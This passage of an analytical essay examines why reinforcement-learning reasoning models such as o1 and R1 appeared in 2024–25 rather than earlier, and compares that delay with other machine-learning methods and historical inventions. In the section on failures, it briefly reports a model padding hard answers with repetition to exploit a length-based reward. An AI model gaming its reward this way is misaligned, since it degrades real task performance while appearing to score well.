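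Several people close to the work still believe that strong models were the main precondition. Noam Brown, in Latent.Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), said that the same approach would have gained almost nothing on GPT-2, and compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. The failure of *STaR* on GPT-2 supports his claim. He also said that reasoning models could have come earlier. The podcast's hosts went further and suggested that OpenAI needed both GPT-4 and GPT-4o first, but noted that nobody had tested this. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that, according to several sources, the leading models of about 2024 were the first that could support reasoning training.

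However, it is circular to use the first successes to decide when the precondition was met. If someone had tried harder and produced reasoning models in 2023, the same argument would have made 2023 the first possible year. Only attempts at reinforcement learning for reasoning on the best models of 2022 and 2023, whether they succeeded or failed, could settle the question.

### The wrong training data

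Gandhi and colleagues' result suggests that earlier base models lacked the right training data. In one version of this explanation, the web changed after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as people posted many step-by-step answers written by AI, and later base models learned from them. In the other, laboratories deliberately added a stage called mid-training, between training on general text and reinforcement learning, that concentrates on mathematics, code and, increasingly, written-out reasoning produced by other models.

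Better data made base models stronger. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired the published model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year, and trained every combination with the same computing budget. Over the six years, better data improved the models as much as a 12.0-fold increase in computing power would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and the tests were easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also did not apply reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't measure how well the base models respond to reasoning training.

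A laboratory can build a reasoning model without relying on AI-written web pages, which is some evidence that a lack of such text was not what delayed reinforcement learning for reasoning. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained the base model for MAI-Thinking-1 without synthetic text and tried to remove AI-generated pages from the data it collected. It then emphasized science, mathematics and code in mid-training. According to Interconnects, Microsoft began reinforcement learning from this mid-trained model, in three specialist runs. The comparison is imperfect because no filter catches every AI-written page, and because the 2026 model had other advantages over one from 2022.

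The web already held examples of people catching their own and each other's errors. Yeo and colleagues searched OpenWebMath, a large collection of mathematical web pages, for phrases typical of a model revising its reasoning. They found many matches in discussion forums, where one person proposes an approach, another finds the flaw and a third tries something else. People had written threads like these for decades before 2022. Gandhi and colleagues also got the Llama model to catch up with the Qwen model by training it further on OpenWebMath text that they had selected and amplified for the four habits. A laboratory could have done the same in 2022 if it had known which habits to select for.

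The mid-training explanation has more support. *Thinking Mid-training* reports that, on the 2024 base model Llama-3-8B, adding a stage of explicit reasoning gave 3.2 times the average accuracy of direct reinforcement learning on five mathematics and science tests, and more than twice that of mid-training on ordinary text. The added stage includes some reinforcement learning, so the gains did not come from the data alone.

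The largest claim for mid-training comes from Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, who spoke with two other researchers and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to 张's Chinese report of the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远*, Millidge said that people had badly underrated mid-training. He estimated that synthetic reasoning data takes a model about 80% of the way to its level after the final reinforcement learning.

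Yeo and colleagues provide a useful check on this figure with their scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over four tests. They also fine-tuned the model on long chains of thought copied from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Training | Average score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.0% | 69% |
| Copied chains of thought only | 47.3% | 92% |
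| Copied chains, then reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 100% |

Copying got the model 92% of the way, in line with Millidge's estimate, but reinforcement learning alone got it 69% of the way. The model learns much of the same thing in both stages, and whichever comes first produces most of the improvement.

A larger problem with reading 80% as a share of the delay is that the copied chains came from a model that had already learned to reason. Much of the synthetic data that laboratories use in 2026 presumably comes from such models too. The team behind o1 had no earlier reasoning model to copy. Millidge's figure therefore describes how easily a later model can gain the results of reinforcement learning by copying, and is weak evidence about whether the first reasoning model could have come sooner.

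Prompting an ordinary model to write reasoning chains is a poor substitute for copying them from a reasoning model. Yeo and colleagues prompted an ordinary model through a fixed sequence of clarifying, breaking down, solving and reflecting, with OpenAI's o1-mini writing the reflections. After fine-tuning on these chains and then reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% on the MATH problems, against 59.4% when trained instead on chains copied from QwQ. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam outside the training material, the scores were 19.2% and 34.6%.

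The kind of example used in fine-tuning matters as well as its quality. When Yeo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on short solutions, later reinforcement learning added almost nothing, while after long ones it added more than three percentage points on MATH. DeepSeekMath, which had been prepared much like the short-solution model, had gained only about five points from reinforcement learning. Teams that fine-tuned on short solutions, a sensible choice at the time, may have hidden the effect they were looking for.

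### The cost of long answers

Extra samples can partly make up for a weak model. With 20 steps at 70% reliability, a group would need about 2,600 attempts instead of 16 to have the same 87% chance of containing a right answer. Making 160 times as many attempts on every problem would be impractical, but training can start from rare successes. Charlie O'Neill, another of Patel's guests, described individual tasks on which reinforcement learning abruptly raises a model's pass rate from 0.5% to 90%. At a 0.5% pass rate, about one in 13 groups of 16 attempts contains a success.

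Measured by information, reinforcement learning looks like a poor use of chips even with a strong model. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token early in ordinary training, and at most a few bits later on. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit for an entire answer, and less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds 12% of the time, the reward carries about 0.53 bits, and if it succeeds 0.08% of the time, about 0.009 bits. Over a 1,000-token answer, even a full bit averages only 0.001 bits per token.

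Someone planning a 2022 computing budget could have done this calculation and chosen a bigger base model. According to 张, Millidge replies that the bits are not equally useful. Training a model to copy an example makes it match every token, including the many that don't matter, which obscures the useful part. The single bit in a reward is about the only thing the trainer wants. Results since 2024 support Millidge's view, at least where answers are easy to check, but few people had such results in 2022.

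A rich laboratory could have afforded reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2022. R1-Zero's final run cost roughly $200,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price. A model the size of GPT-3 uses nearly five times as many parameters per token as DeepSeek's, so if the chips of 2022 also did a third as much work per dollar, the same run would have cost nearly $3 million. This estimate is rough, and a research programme needs many failed runs for each good one. But DeepMind was already sampling about 680,000 answers per round in its 2022 experiment, and R1-Zero's whole run sampled about eight times as many, though its answers were much longer.

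Universities had less capacity for these experiments. Yeo and colleagues wanted to repeat their work on a 32-billion-parameter model but gave up because it needed too many chips. They blamed the public software as much as the method. The software kept several copies of the model in memory, because one system wrote the answers and another did the learning, and each waited while the other worked. Answers of very different lengths added to the delay, since a whole batch had to wait for the longest one. This was in early 2025, after o1 and R1, so the tools available to academics in 2022 were almost certainly no better.

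Long answers also need a long context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Lambert calls this a prerequisite for advanced reasoning. GPT-3's window was about 2,000 tokens, and R1-Zero's answers could be more than 30 times that long. But Yeo and colleagues got their 25-point gain on MATH from a model trained with a window of 4,096 tokens, so a first demonstration needed a much shorter window than a finished product. In a separate test with equal numbers of training samples, Llama-3.1-8B did better with a window of 8,000 tokens than with 4,000 or 16,000. Longer windows help only after more training, which makes them more expensive to test.

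### Failures that look like bugs

Machine learning has little theory for predicting whether a method will work. When a new method fails, the cause could be the idea, a bug or a badly chosen setting, and the score looks the same in each case.

Yeo and colleagues ran into most of these problems. They started with models they had fine-tuned on long chains of thought and used a simple reward of 1 for a right answer. The models' answers grew until they filled the context window, and accuracy during training fell to nearly zero. Yeo and colleagues then made the reward depend on length, so that a short right answer received a higher reward than a long one and a short wrong answer received a larger penalty than a long one. This stabilized training, but as it continued, the model began padding its answers to hard questions with repetition. They added a penalty for repeated phrases, and performance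 improved.

They also tried REINFORCE++, a simpler algorithm, which was much less stable than PPO. They could not tell whether the algorithm or their settings were at fault, and drew no general conclusion. Someone testing reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2022 would have had the same trouble interpreting a failure, without a published success to show that the details were at fault.

It can be quite reasonable to give up on an idea that works. Say a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a method is sound, and that a sound method has a one-in-five chance of working in any given attempt, because of bugs and bad settings. After $n$ failures, the chance that it is sound is

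$$\frac{0.5\times 0.8^{\,n}}{0.5\times 0.8^{\,n}+0.5}$$

The probability that the method works is about 25% after five failures and 10% after ten. Most people would have moved to a project with better odds long before the tenth. Once a competitor has shown that the method works, there is much more reason to continue, because every failure now points to a bug.

Others followed quickly, which fits this account. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and Lambert's list of notable reasoning-model reports includes a fully open replication of training directly from a base model by 31 March. The list has 26 reports for 2025, including R1. One of them, Kimi 1.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the same date as R1, so its developers must have been working on it well before they could read DeepSeek's method.

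The followers had stronger public base models and R1's published details, as well as the knowledge that the method worked. OpenAI's history is more direct evidence. Hunter Lightman told Sequoia Capital that the model that convinced him came after "a bunch of fixes and changes". It scored higher on mathematics than any of the special-purpose systems the team had built.

R1-Zero needed neither a length-dependent reward nor a repetition penalty, so it is harder to judge how much of this trouble was unavoidable. A strong base model seems to make the method more tolerant of mistakes. If so, researchers with weaker models had to get more details right before they saw any gain, and weak models and bugs are overlapping explanations for the same months of delay.

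### Misjudgement and other priorities

Perhaps the problem was easier than the experts thought. Brown told Latent.Space about a conversation with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They agreed that making models larger would become unaffordable before it produced superintelligence, and that the field needed some way for models to reason. Brown expected this to be a large open research question that would take a long time to answer, but Sutskever thought it might not be so hard. Brown now says he was "convinced incorrectly" and that the problem was easier than he thought.

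Brown's mistake is informative because he was better placed than almost anyone to avoid it. He had built programs that play poker and the board game Diplomacy, and had seen extra thinking time bring large gains in games. If he overestimated the difficulty, researchers without that background probably did too, and some likely chose other projects as a result.

People at OpenAI disagreed about what the additional method should be. By Brown's account, many of the researchers who looked at reinforcement learning and reasoning cared more about getting the most out of limited training data than about letting a model use more computing power on each answer. Letting the model think longer began as a baseline for comparison with cleverer ideas. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team had often discussed how to make a model backtrack and correct itself, and that these abilities then emerged almost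 on their own.

Research fashions also contributed to the delay. Reinforcement learning with large neural networks was the exciting subject from about 2015 to 2019, Brown said, and much of that work prized learning from scratch, without human data. Those researchers saw pre-training on human text as a kind of impurity. Ilge Akkaya joined OpenAI's robotics team because she expected robots to be the way forward. Then GPT-3 succeeded with hardly any reinforcement learning, and many people lost faith in the technique. The method behind o1 needed enthusiasm for both pre-training and reinforcement learning, which was unusual for a few years around 2021.

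According to Brown, someone who left OpenAI for a competing lab after the discovery but before the announcement of o1 did not think the new models were a big deal. When o1 came out, the person's new colleagues were astonished, and the lab reorganised its research around reasoning. This is a single second-hand anecdote, and Brown has a stake in the importance of o1. If it is accurate, even a person who knew about the results could underrate them.

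Alibaba, DeepSeek and Google all showed reasoning models within about 14 weeks of the announcement of o1-preview in September 2024. Training a strong new base model, inventing a method and developing it takes longer than that, so these companies must have already had most of what they needed in September. The announcement gave them a reason to make reasoning a priority. This doesn't show that they could have built such models in 2022.

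The main evidence against misjudgement at OpenAI is an account in the notes to the Latent.Space episode, described there as neither well known nor confirmed. According to this account, Sutskever worked in 2021, after GPT-3, on a project code-named GPT-Zero, which explored giving models more computing power when they answer. If it is true, one of OpenAI's most senior researchers was working on the problem three years before o1, with models of GPT-3's generation. In that case, OpenAI had both the idea and an interest in it, so weak models and failed attempts must explain more of the delay.

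GPT-Zero may not have involved reinforcement learning, however. OpenAI's verifier of October 2021 also used extra computing power on each answer, picking the best of 100 attempts. A project of that kind could have succeeded early on the wrong version of the problem and left everyone satisfied that they were already working on reasoning.

### Secrecy

OpenAI did keep some of its work secret. Brown told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that he did not think the decision to hide o1's chains of thought had been contentious, and compared it with keeping a leading model's weights private. The story of the departing researcher also confirms that some time passed between the discovery and the announcement. Brown did not say how much, but the Q\* reports suggest at least ten months.

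Secrecy can delay rivals' success as well as public knowledge of the first success. For DeepSeek, at least, an earlier announcement by OpenAI would probably have saved less than ten months. DeepSeek published R1 about four months after o1-preview. If OpenAI had announced a working method in November 2023, the same gap would have put R1 in March 2024, ten months before its actual release. But DeepSeek didn't finish V3, the base model for R1, until the end of 2024, and its attempts with smaller models had failed.

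The anecdote about the departing researcher also suggests that secrecy mattered less than disbelief. The researcher left with knowledge of the work, but the competing laboratory did nothing with it until the public scores appeared. A duty of confidentiality may explain the delay, which would mean secrecy did matter, but Brown attributes it to the researcher's low opinion of the results.

### Dividing up the 32 months

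OpenAI's delay is the clearest one to divide into stages. It lasted 32 months, from the chain-of-thought paper in January 2022 to o1-preview in September 2024. GPT-4 finished training seven months in, and the reports about Q\* came 22 months in. If Q\* was the first working version, OpenAI spent the last ten months developing it in secret. The dispute is mainly about the 15 months between the end of GPT-4's training and the Q\* reports.

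| Explanation | Months it could account for at OpenAI | What sets the range |
|---|---|---|
| Weak base models | 7 to 22 | GPT-4 existed from month 7; Q\* came before GPT-4o |
| Training data | Few beyond those above | Forums already held suitable text; copied chains did not yet exist |
| Cost and software | Part of the last 10 | The run was affordable, but the systems took time to build |
| Failures that looked like bugs | Up to 15, and part of the last 10 | Many setbacks, by the team's own account |
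| Misjudgement | Up to 15 | Brown's admission, against a possible project in 2021 |
| Secrecy | Up to 10, overlapping with development | Hid the result without postponing it |

The ranges overlap, so they add up to more than 32. The top of the weak-model range is already generous because it assumes that OpenAI got the method working almost as soon as it had a strong enough model. That would mean the original GPT-4 was not good enough but an unreleased successor was. Latent.Space's suggestion that GPT-4o was also necessary does not fit if Q\* was early o1, because GPT-4o came out six months after the Q\* reports.

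Weak models, failed attempts and misjudgement probably each account for some of the disputed 15 months, but there is no good way to tell which accounts for the most. GPT-4 could produce right answers, but it may not have been able to make use of long ones. When a model is on the edge of being good enough, bugs do the most damage and sceptics have the best excuse to abandon the approach.

The delay had a different mix of causes at other organisations. Google had Minerva in mid-2022 but no model to match GPT-4 until early 2024, so weak models could explain most of its delay if a model of Minerva's standard was not good enough for reinforcement learning to work. Universities lacked the chips throughout. DeepSeek is the best documented example of a laboratory waiting for a precondition, because it had the idea, the algorithm and a verifiable source of reward before it had a strong enough base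 model.

OpenAI could narrow the range cheaply by running R1-Zero's recipe on the GPT-4 base model of August 2022. A large gain would suggest that most of the disputed months were spent searching for the method, while a failure like those of DeepSeek's small models would suggest they were spent waiting for a stronger model. Outsiders can run the same test only on that year's public models, such as the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Those models were much weaker at mathematics than GPT-4, so a failure would prove very little, though a success would be striking.

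## Delays in other machine-learning methods

Reinforcement learning for reasoning became a public product 32 months after the first paper on chains of thought. Several methods that now look just as basic took far longer. The dates below are approximate, and the date when each method became possible again depends on which version counts as working.

| Method | Possible date | First demonstration | Wide use | Precondition that seems to have bound |
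|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1982 to 1986 | Late 1980s, then nearly universal after 2012 | None clear before 1986; afterwards computing power and data |
| Deep convolutional networks | 1986 | 1989 | 2012 | Computing power and labelled images |
| Rectified linear units | 1986 | 2009 to 2011 | 2012 | Perhaps none |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2015 | 2022 | A better training recipe, more than computing power |
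| Transformer | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 to 2020 | Component techniques, then computing power |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | June 2020 | July 2020 | 2022 | A large enough language model |

### Where the years went

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a neural network contributed to the network's error, so that training can correct every layer. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had proposed it for neural networks by 1982. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it in 1986, with networks so small that the large computers of 1970 could probably have trained them. So most of the 16-year delay seems to have been the time it took to find the method, not a wait for better computers. Few people were looking for it, because interest in neural networks had collapsed around 1970.

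Convolutional networks slide the same small pattern detectors across a whole image. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten postcodes in 1989, three years after backpropagation caught on. The method took over computer vision 23 years later, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a much larger network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two gaming graphics cards for about six days. Neither the photographs nor the cards existed in 1989. *AI Generations* (2025) describes the decades up to the 2010s as a period when algorithms were the limiting factor, and data and computing power mattered less. That fits backpropagation quite well, but a lack of data and chips caused most of the delay for convolutional networks.

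The rectified linear unit is a small change to the function that each artificial neuron applies to its input. For years that function was usually an S-shaped curve, and the slope of the standard curve is never more than 0.25. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes layer by layer, so after ten layers the error signal can shrink by a factor of about a million ($0.25^{10}\approx 10^{-6}$) unless large weights compensate. The rectified linear unit, $\max(0,x)$, has a slope of exactly 1 for every positive input. Kunihiko Fukushima used it in a model of vision in 1969, and anyone with backpropagation could have tried it in 1986, but researchers showed its advantage only between 2009 and 2011. It matters most in deep networks, which few people trained before the mid-2000s, so researchers may have had little reason to try it for some of the 23 years between 1986 and 2009.

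Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues showed in 2015 that this works, though the pictures were poor. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel matched some of the best image generators by using a better network and simplifying the training objective so that the network only had to predict the noise. Their small-image model trained in under 11 hours on eight chips, so a lack of computing power is a weak explanation for the five-year delay. More likely, most of the field was focused on a rival method, generative adversarial networks, which was already producing sharp pictures. OpenAI's verifiers may have had a similar effect on reasoning research.

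The transformer had the shortest delay of the older methods. It combines attention (2014), which lets a network use any earlier part of its input; residual connections (2015), which let a signal skip past a layer; and layer normalization (2016), which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range. Google published it in June 2017, less than a year after the last of these parts appeared.

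The delay for reasoning looks fairly ordinary next to these, with at most about 15 disputed months of search and perhaps ten of development. It was short compared with any delay before 2015, when the field was far smaller. But the comparison makes the field look faster than it is, because all six methods succeeded. A method that was possible in 1990 and is still undiscovered would have a longer search time than any of them.

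### Chain-of-thought prompting

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving selected users access to GPT-3. By July some of them had noticed that the model failed most simple multiplication problems but could often solve them if the prompt set up a conversation with a fictional character who worked through the steps. Some of these users were playing AI Dungeon, a text adventure game with a version that ran on GPT-3. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and others kept rediscovering it, including members of the volunteer research group EleutherAI and academics who called the written steps a "scratchpad".

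The paper that made the technique standard came from Google in January 2022. It used the same method as the apple problem, with a few worked examples at the start of the prompt. In a later version of the paper, Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, solved 18% of the GSM8K word problems when the examples gave only answers and 57% when they included the steps. OpenAI had set the previous record of 55% with its verifier. In May 2022 researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google dropped the examples. Adding the words "Let's think step by step" to each question raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on the same test from 10.4% to 40.7%.

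This is the clearest case of search in the table. Once GPT-3 existed, the experiment needed no training, no new data and very little computing power, and a user could try dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Backpropagation also went unused for years, but testing it required writing a program and knowing which network to build.

In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the chain-of-thought paper. He treats the gap as a warning about testing models before release, because a public model had turned out to be much more capable than people thought. But if the July 2020 conversations count as the first working demonstration, the search took a month or two. The other year and a half went into turning a trick that hobbyists knew into a measured result that researchers believed.

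Several things probably slowed that down. The early evidence was transcripts, without scores on a standard test. OpenAI kept a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, so many academics could not easily try it. Prompting also looked more like a knack than a research topic, and the best techniques spread through blogs and social media. A forecaster who read only papers would have learned of the effect 18 months late.

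The original GPT-3 may also have gained less from the same prompts, because the versions in the 2022 papers had received further training since 2020, some of it in following instructions. Model size certainly mattered. The Decoder's *Deeper insights into AI language models* notes that the Google researchers saw better results only above about 100 billion parameters in their tests. GPT-3 had 175 billion and its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Somebody who tried the technique on GPT-2 in 2019 would have got fluent nonsense and rightly concluded that it did not work on any model they could use.

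### Methods that only pay off at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts training methods by whether their benefit depends on computing power. It compares each new method with the one it replaces at two levels of computing power. A method is compute-independent if the gain is about the same at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helps little or does harm at the lower level but helps a lot at the higher one.

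The arithmetic shows how a good method can look bad. Suppose the old method's error falls with training compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$ and the new method's as $bC^{-\beta}$. The compute-equivalent gain $f$ follows from setting the new method's error at compute $C/f$ equal to the old one's at $C$:

$$b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\beta}=a\,C^{-\alpha}\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(C)=\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

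If the two exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If $\alpha$ is three quarters of $\beta$, the gain grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold. A method that needs twice the compute of the old one at $10^{16}$ operations has a gain of 0.5 at that scale, but would have a gain of 5 at $10^{20}$ and 50 at $10^{24}$. A researcher limited to $10^{16}$ operations would reasonably reject it.

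Sanderson and colleagues estimated gains for seven methods, mostly from the papers that introduced them:

| Method | What it does | Estimated gain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all tokens at once | 20–50x | Dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of a large network for each token | 7–11x | Dependent |
| Sparse attention | Looks back at only some earlier tokens | 4.8–7x | Dependent |
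| Multi-query attention | Shares memory between parts of the attention step | About 1x in training, but much faster answers | Dependent |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encode how far apart two tokens are | 1.7x | Independent |
| Layer normalization | Steadies the numbers inside the network | 1.67x | Independent |
| FlashAttention | Uses a chip's memory more efficiently | 1x, but 2–4x faster to run | Independent |

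Nearly all the big gains are in the dependent group. The classification required much judgement because Sanderson and colleagues had to infer from published results where each method's benefits appear.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran a small test, training language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Both of the dependent methods they tried did harm at the smaller size, with a gain of 0.67 for multi-query attention and 0.52 for sparse attention. At the larger size, the gains were 0.93 and 0.96. The real improvement may be bigger, because for the larger models they list a lower best error for both methods than for the unmodified model, which under their own rule should give a gain of at least 1. Rotary embeddings and layer normalization helped at both sizes, but less at the larger one. Together with FlashAttention, they gave a gain of 3.5x on the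 small model and 1.8x on the large one, so "independent" describes these methods only loosely.

Two sizes so close together are weak evidence of a trend. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of transformers and compared them with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before 2017 and that read text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the fitted curves to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

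Most other changes showed no such growth. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four later improvements to the transformer, including rotary embeddings and the newer kind of normalization, the efficiency gap stayed about the same at every size they tested. Combining all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs, gave a 7.9-fold improvement on a small model, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

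They then extrapolated to 2023, when they put a typical large training run at $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations. At that scale, they estimated a total gain of about 3,400-fold: 352-fold from switching from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7-fold from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, and 2.6-fold from everything else. At $10^{16}$ operations, which a student could run, the same decade of progress amounts to perhaps 20-fold. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, so the 2023 figures depend on a long extrapolation, and changing an exponent by a few percent would change them a lot. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20–50x gain for the transformer from the translation results in the original paper.

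A mistake in the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text was hard to see at small scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most extra compute into bigger models. In 2022 DeepMind found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules work about equally well at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested and diverge only at larger ones. Other researchers have since traced the error partly to details that a careful small experiment could have caught, such as leaving some parameters out of the count, so the delay was partly an oversight.

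If a method really does need scale, though, its possible date comes only when that scale becomes affordable, and researchers could not have shortened the wait by being cleverer. Sanderson and colleagues trace mixture of experts to 1991 and find its highest gains in models that take more than $10^{23}$ operations to train. Dating the search from 1991 would wrongly suggest that researchers ignored a good idea for decades. DeepSeek's failure to get reasoning out of its small models is probably another case of a method that needed scale.

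Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power would also limit the discovery of new methods, because researchers could not tell which methods are worth having. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme version of this in its appendix. The usual model multiplies the quality of algorithms $A$ by training compute $T$, so a better algorithm always helps. In the appendix's alternative, better algorithms help only while $T$ is larger than $A$. A sudden supply of excellent ideas would then not help until somebody had built enough computers to use them.

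A researcher with a small budget can still get some evidence about whether a method will work at scale. In *How to Spot High-Impact Technologies*, the AI researcher and investor Andrew Ng suggests asking whether an idea that does not work yet would improve on computers 10 or 100 times faster. In practice, that means measuring a method at several small sizes and paying more attention to how its score changes with size than to the score itself. Multi-query attention would have looked interesting by this measure at 50 million parameters, even though its score would have been too low. Ng reports that this kind of instinct was right about deep learning, but that he expected robots that move around and handle objects to arrive sooner than they did. The trend has to continue for a long way before the method becomes useful, and small experiments cannot show whether it will.

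### GPT-3.5 in 2018

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and invented PPO, thinks that with full hindsight a few people could have built something near GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so he is describing a delay of three or four years. He mentions nanoGPT, a program for training language models that one person wrote in about half a year and that runs on a single machine.

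NanoGPT is good evidence that a few people can write the code, but it usually trains models the size of GPT-2, and GPT-3.5 needs far more computation. A good server in 2018 held eight Nvidia V100 chips. If each chip managed about 40 trillion useful operations a second, a third of its peak speed, the server would do $3.2\times10^{14}$ operations a second. GPT-2 took roughly $10^{21}$ operations to train, which that server could do in 36 days. GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$, which would take the same server 30 years.

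Knowledge of later methods could make up much of the difference. Patel and Han measured a 12.0-fold gain from data and a 3.7-fold gain from model designs. If these gains multiply and carry over to larger models, a team with the methods of 2025 could match GPT-3 with 1/44 of the compute, which would take eight months on one server or one month on eight. OpenAI was already using 256 somewhat older chips in 2018 to train a program that played the video game Dota 2, so it had the hardware. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the combined gain in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues was far below the product of the separate gains.

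Most of that saving comes from data, so the team would have needed to know which web pages to keep as well as the right architecture. GPT-3.5 also relied on contractors, whom OpenAI paid to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. The few people in Schulman's version would therefore have needed some outside help, though not much.

The blogger Dynomight calculates that BlueGene/L, the fastest computer in the world in 2005, could have trained GPT-2 in about 41 days. That estimate assumes the transformer architecture. With LSTMs, which did exist in 2005, training would have taken 77 times as long, or more than eight years. A reader of the blog doubted that there was enough text, because GPT-2 learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google was already indexing some 8 billion pages in 2005, about a thousand times as many as GPT-2 used, so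 picking out the good ones without Reddit would have been harder than finding enough text.

Dynomight then imagines that civilization collapses and the survivors' descendants rebuild the technology of 2005, remembering only that $10^{21}$ operations are enough to train a useful text generator on a lot of text. Dynomight guesses they would build one sooner than we did, even without knowing about the transformer, because they would know the search was worth funding. Engineers planning the moon landing in 1961 had that kind of knowledge because they understood the physics and could estimate the cost, but nobody working on language models in 2000 knew how to improve them, what it would cost or how good the result might be.

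The best reading of Schulman's remark seems to be that hindsight would give his small team a list of technical choices and a direction to take. A larger team could have found many of those choices by experiment, but it could not easily have found the direction that way. 张 reports that Charlie O'Neill made a related point on Patel's podcast. While DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games, Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train models to predict the next token in large amounts of text. O'Neill attributes that choice to human intuition, because no one was optimizing a target that pointed to it.

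Schulman also describes a failure that hindsight about methods would not have fixed. Universe, which OpenAI released in 2016, was an attempt to train one general agent by reinforcement learning on a large collection of games and other computer tasks. The system was unwieldy, and the agents did not generalize to new tasks. He now thinks the idea was right but perhaps a decade too early. Agents trained on many environments today start from a language model pretrained on much of the web, which nobody had in 2016. The team would have needed to know to put Universe aside and build the language model first.

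## How long inventions have waited after becoming possible

Machine learning offers only a handful of delays to study, nearly all from the past 50 years, but other technologies have a much longer record. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2010), the economist Alex Tabarrok sorted ideas into three groups. Some are ahead of their time, like Leonardo da Vinci's helicopter, which nobody in his day could have built. Others are of their time, and several people reach them independently, as with calculus, evolution and the telephone. Tabarrok was most interested in ideas behind their time, which people could have had much earlier.

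Randomized trials are his most important example. Aristotle or one of his students could have recommended testing treatments this way, and medicine might have looked very different. Experimental economics took off only in the 1960s, though Adam Smith could have invented it. A smaller case is "bullet time", the effect in *The Matrix* (1999) in which the camera seems to circle a frozen scene. The effect mainly requires several cameras that fire together from different angles.

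Tabarrok also suggested why such ideas stay undiscovered. Anyone who proposes one will be asked why, if it is so good, nobody has done it before. Someone whose idea depends on a new material or machine can answer that it only recently became possible. The question is fair, since most ideas that people have ignored for a century are bad, but it discourages people from pursuing the few good ones.

### When the clock starts

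Jason Crawford has collected cases of inventions that seem to have come late, including the bicycle. In The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, he argues that a wait needs explaining only if it was abnormally long. He measures the wait from when the invention was technically possible and somebody was willing to pay what it cost. Technical possibility can depend on science, components, materials or manufacturing methods. Korean printers had movable type before Gutenberg, but Crawford thinks it didn't spread because it lacked a market.

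Crawford measures an invention's wait from when inventors could have made a practical version, one powerful, cheap and reliable enough to use. He calls early light bulbs prototypes because they burned out too quickly. His starting point is often later than the possible date, which is set by the first version that works at all. His waits are then shorter because they leave out some time that would otherwise count as search or development.

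Even after an invention becomes possible, Crawford expects a wait, because somebody has to get the idea, find the time and money, and work through the failures. He finds a wait of several years unsurprising for a recent invention, several decades for one from the 18th or 19th century, and centuries for earlier ones. More than 50 years passed between Thomas Newcomen's steam engine and James Watt's, and more than ten between Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin and the drug. Waits get shorter as more people do research, news travels faster and markets grow. They get longer when people disapprove of the invention, as many did of labour-saving machines in the 1600s.

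Crawford is more struck by late inventions in major industries than by wheeled luggage, a favourite example because suitcases and wheels had both existed for so long. Wheeled suitcases are a niche product, and few inventors would have had much reason to work on them. One late invention in a major industry was the cotton gin, a wooden box with a wire mesh and a toothed drum. Plantation owners copied it by hand once they had heard of it.

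### What it takes to show that a delay was real

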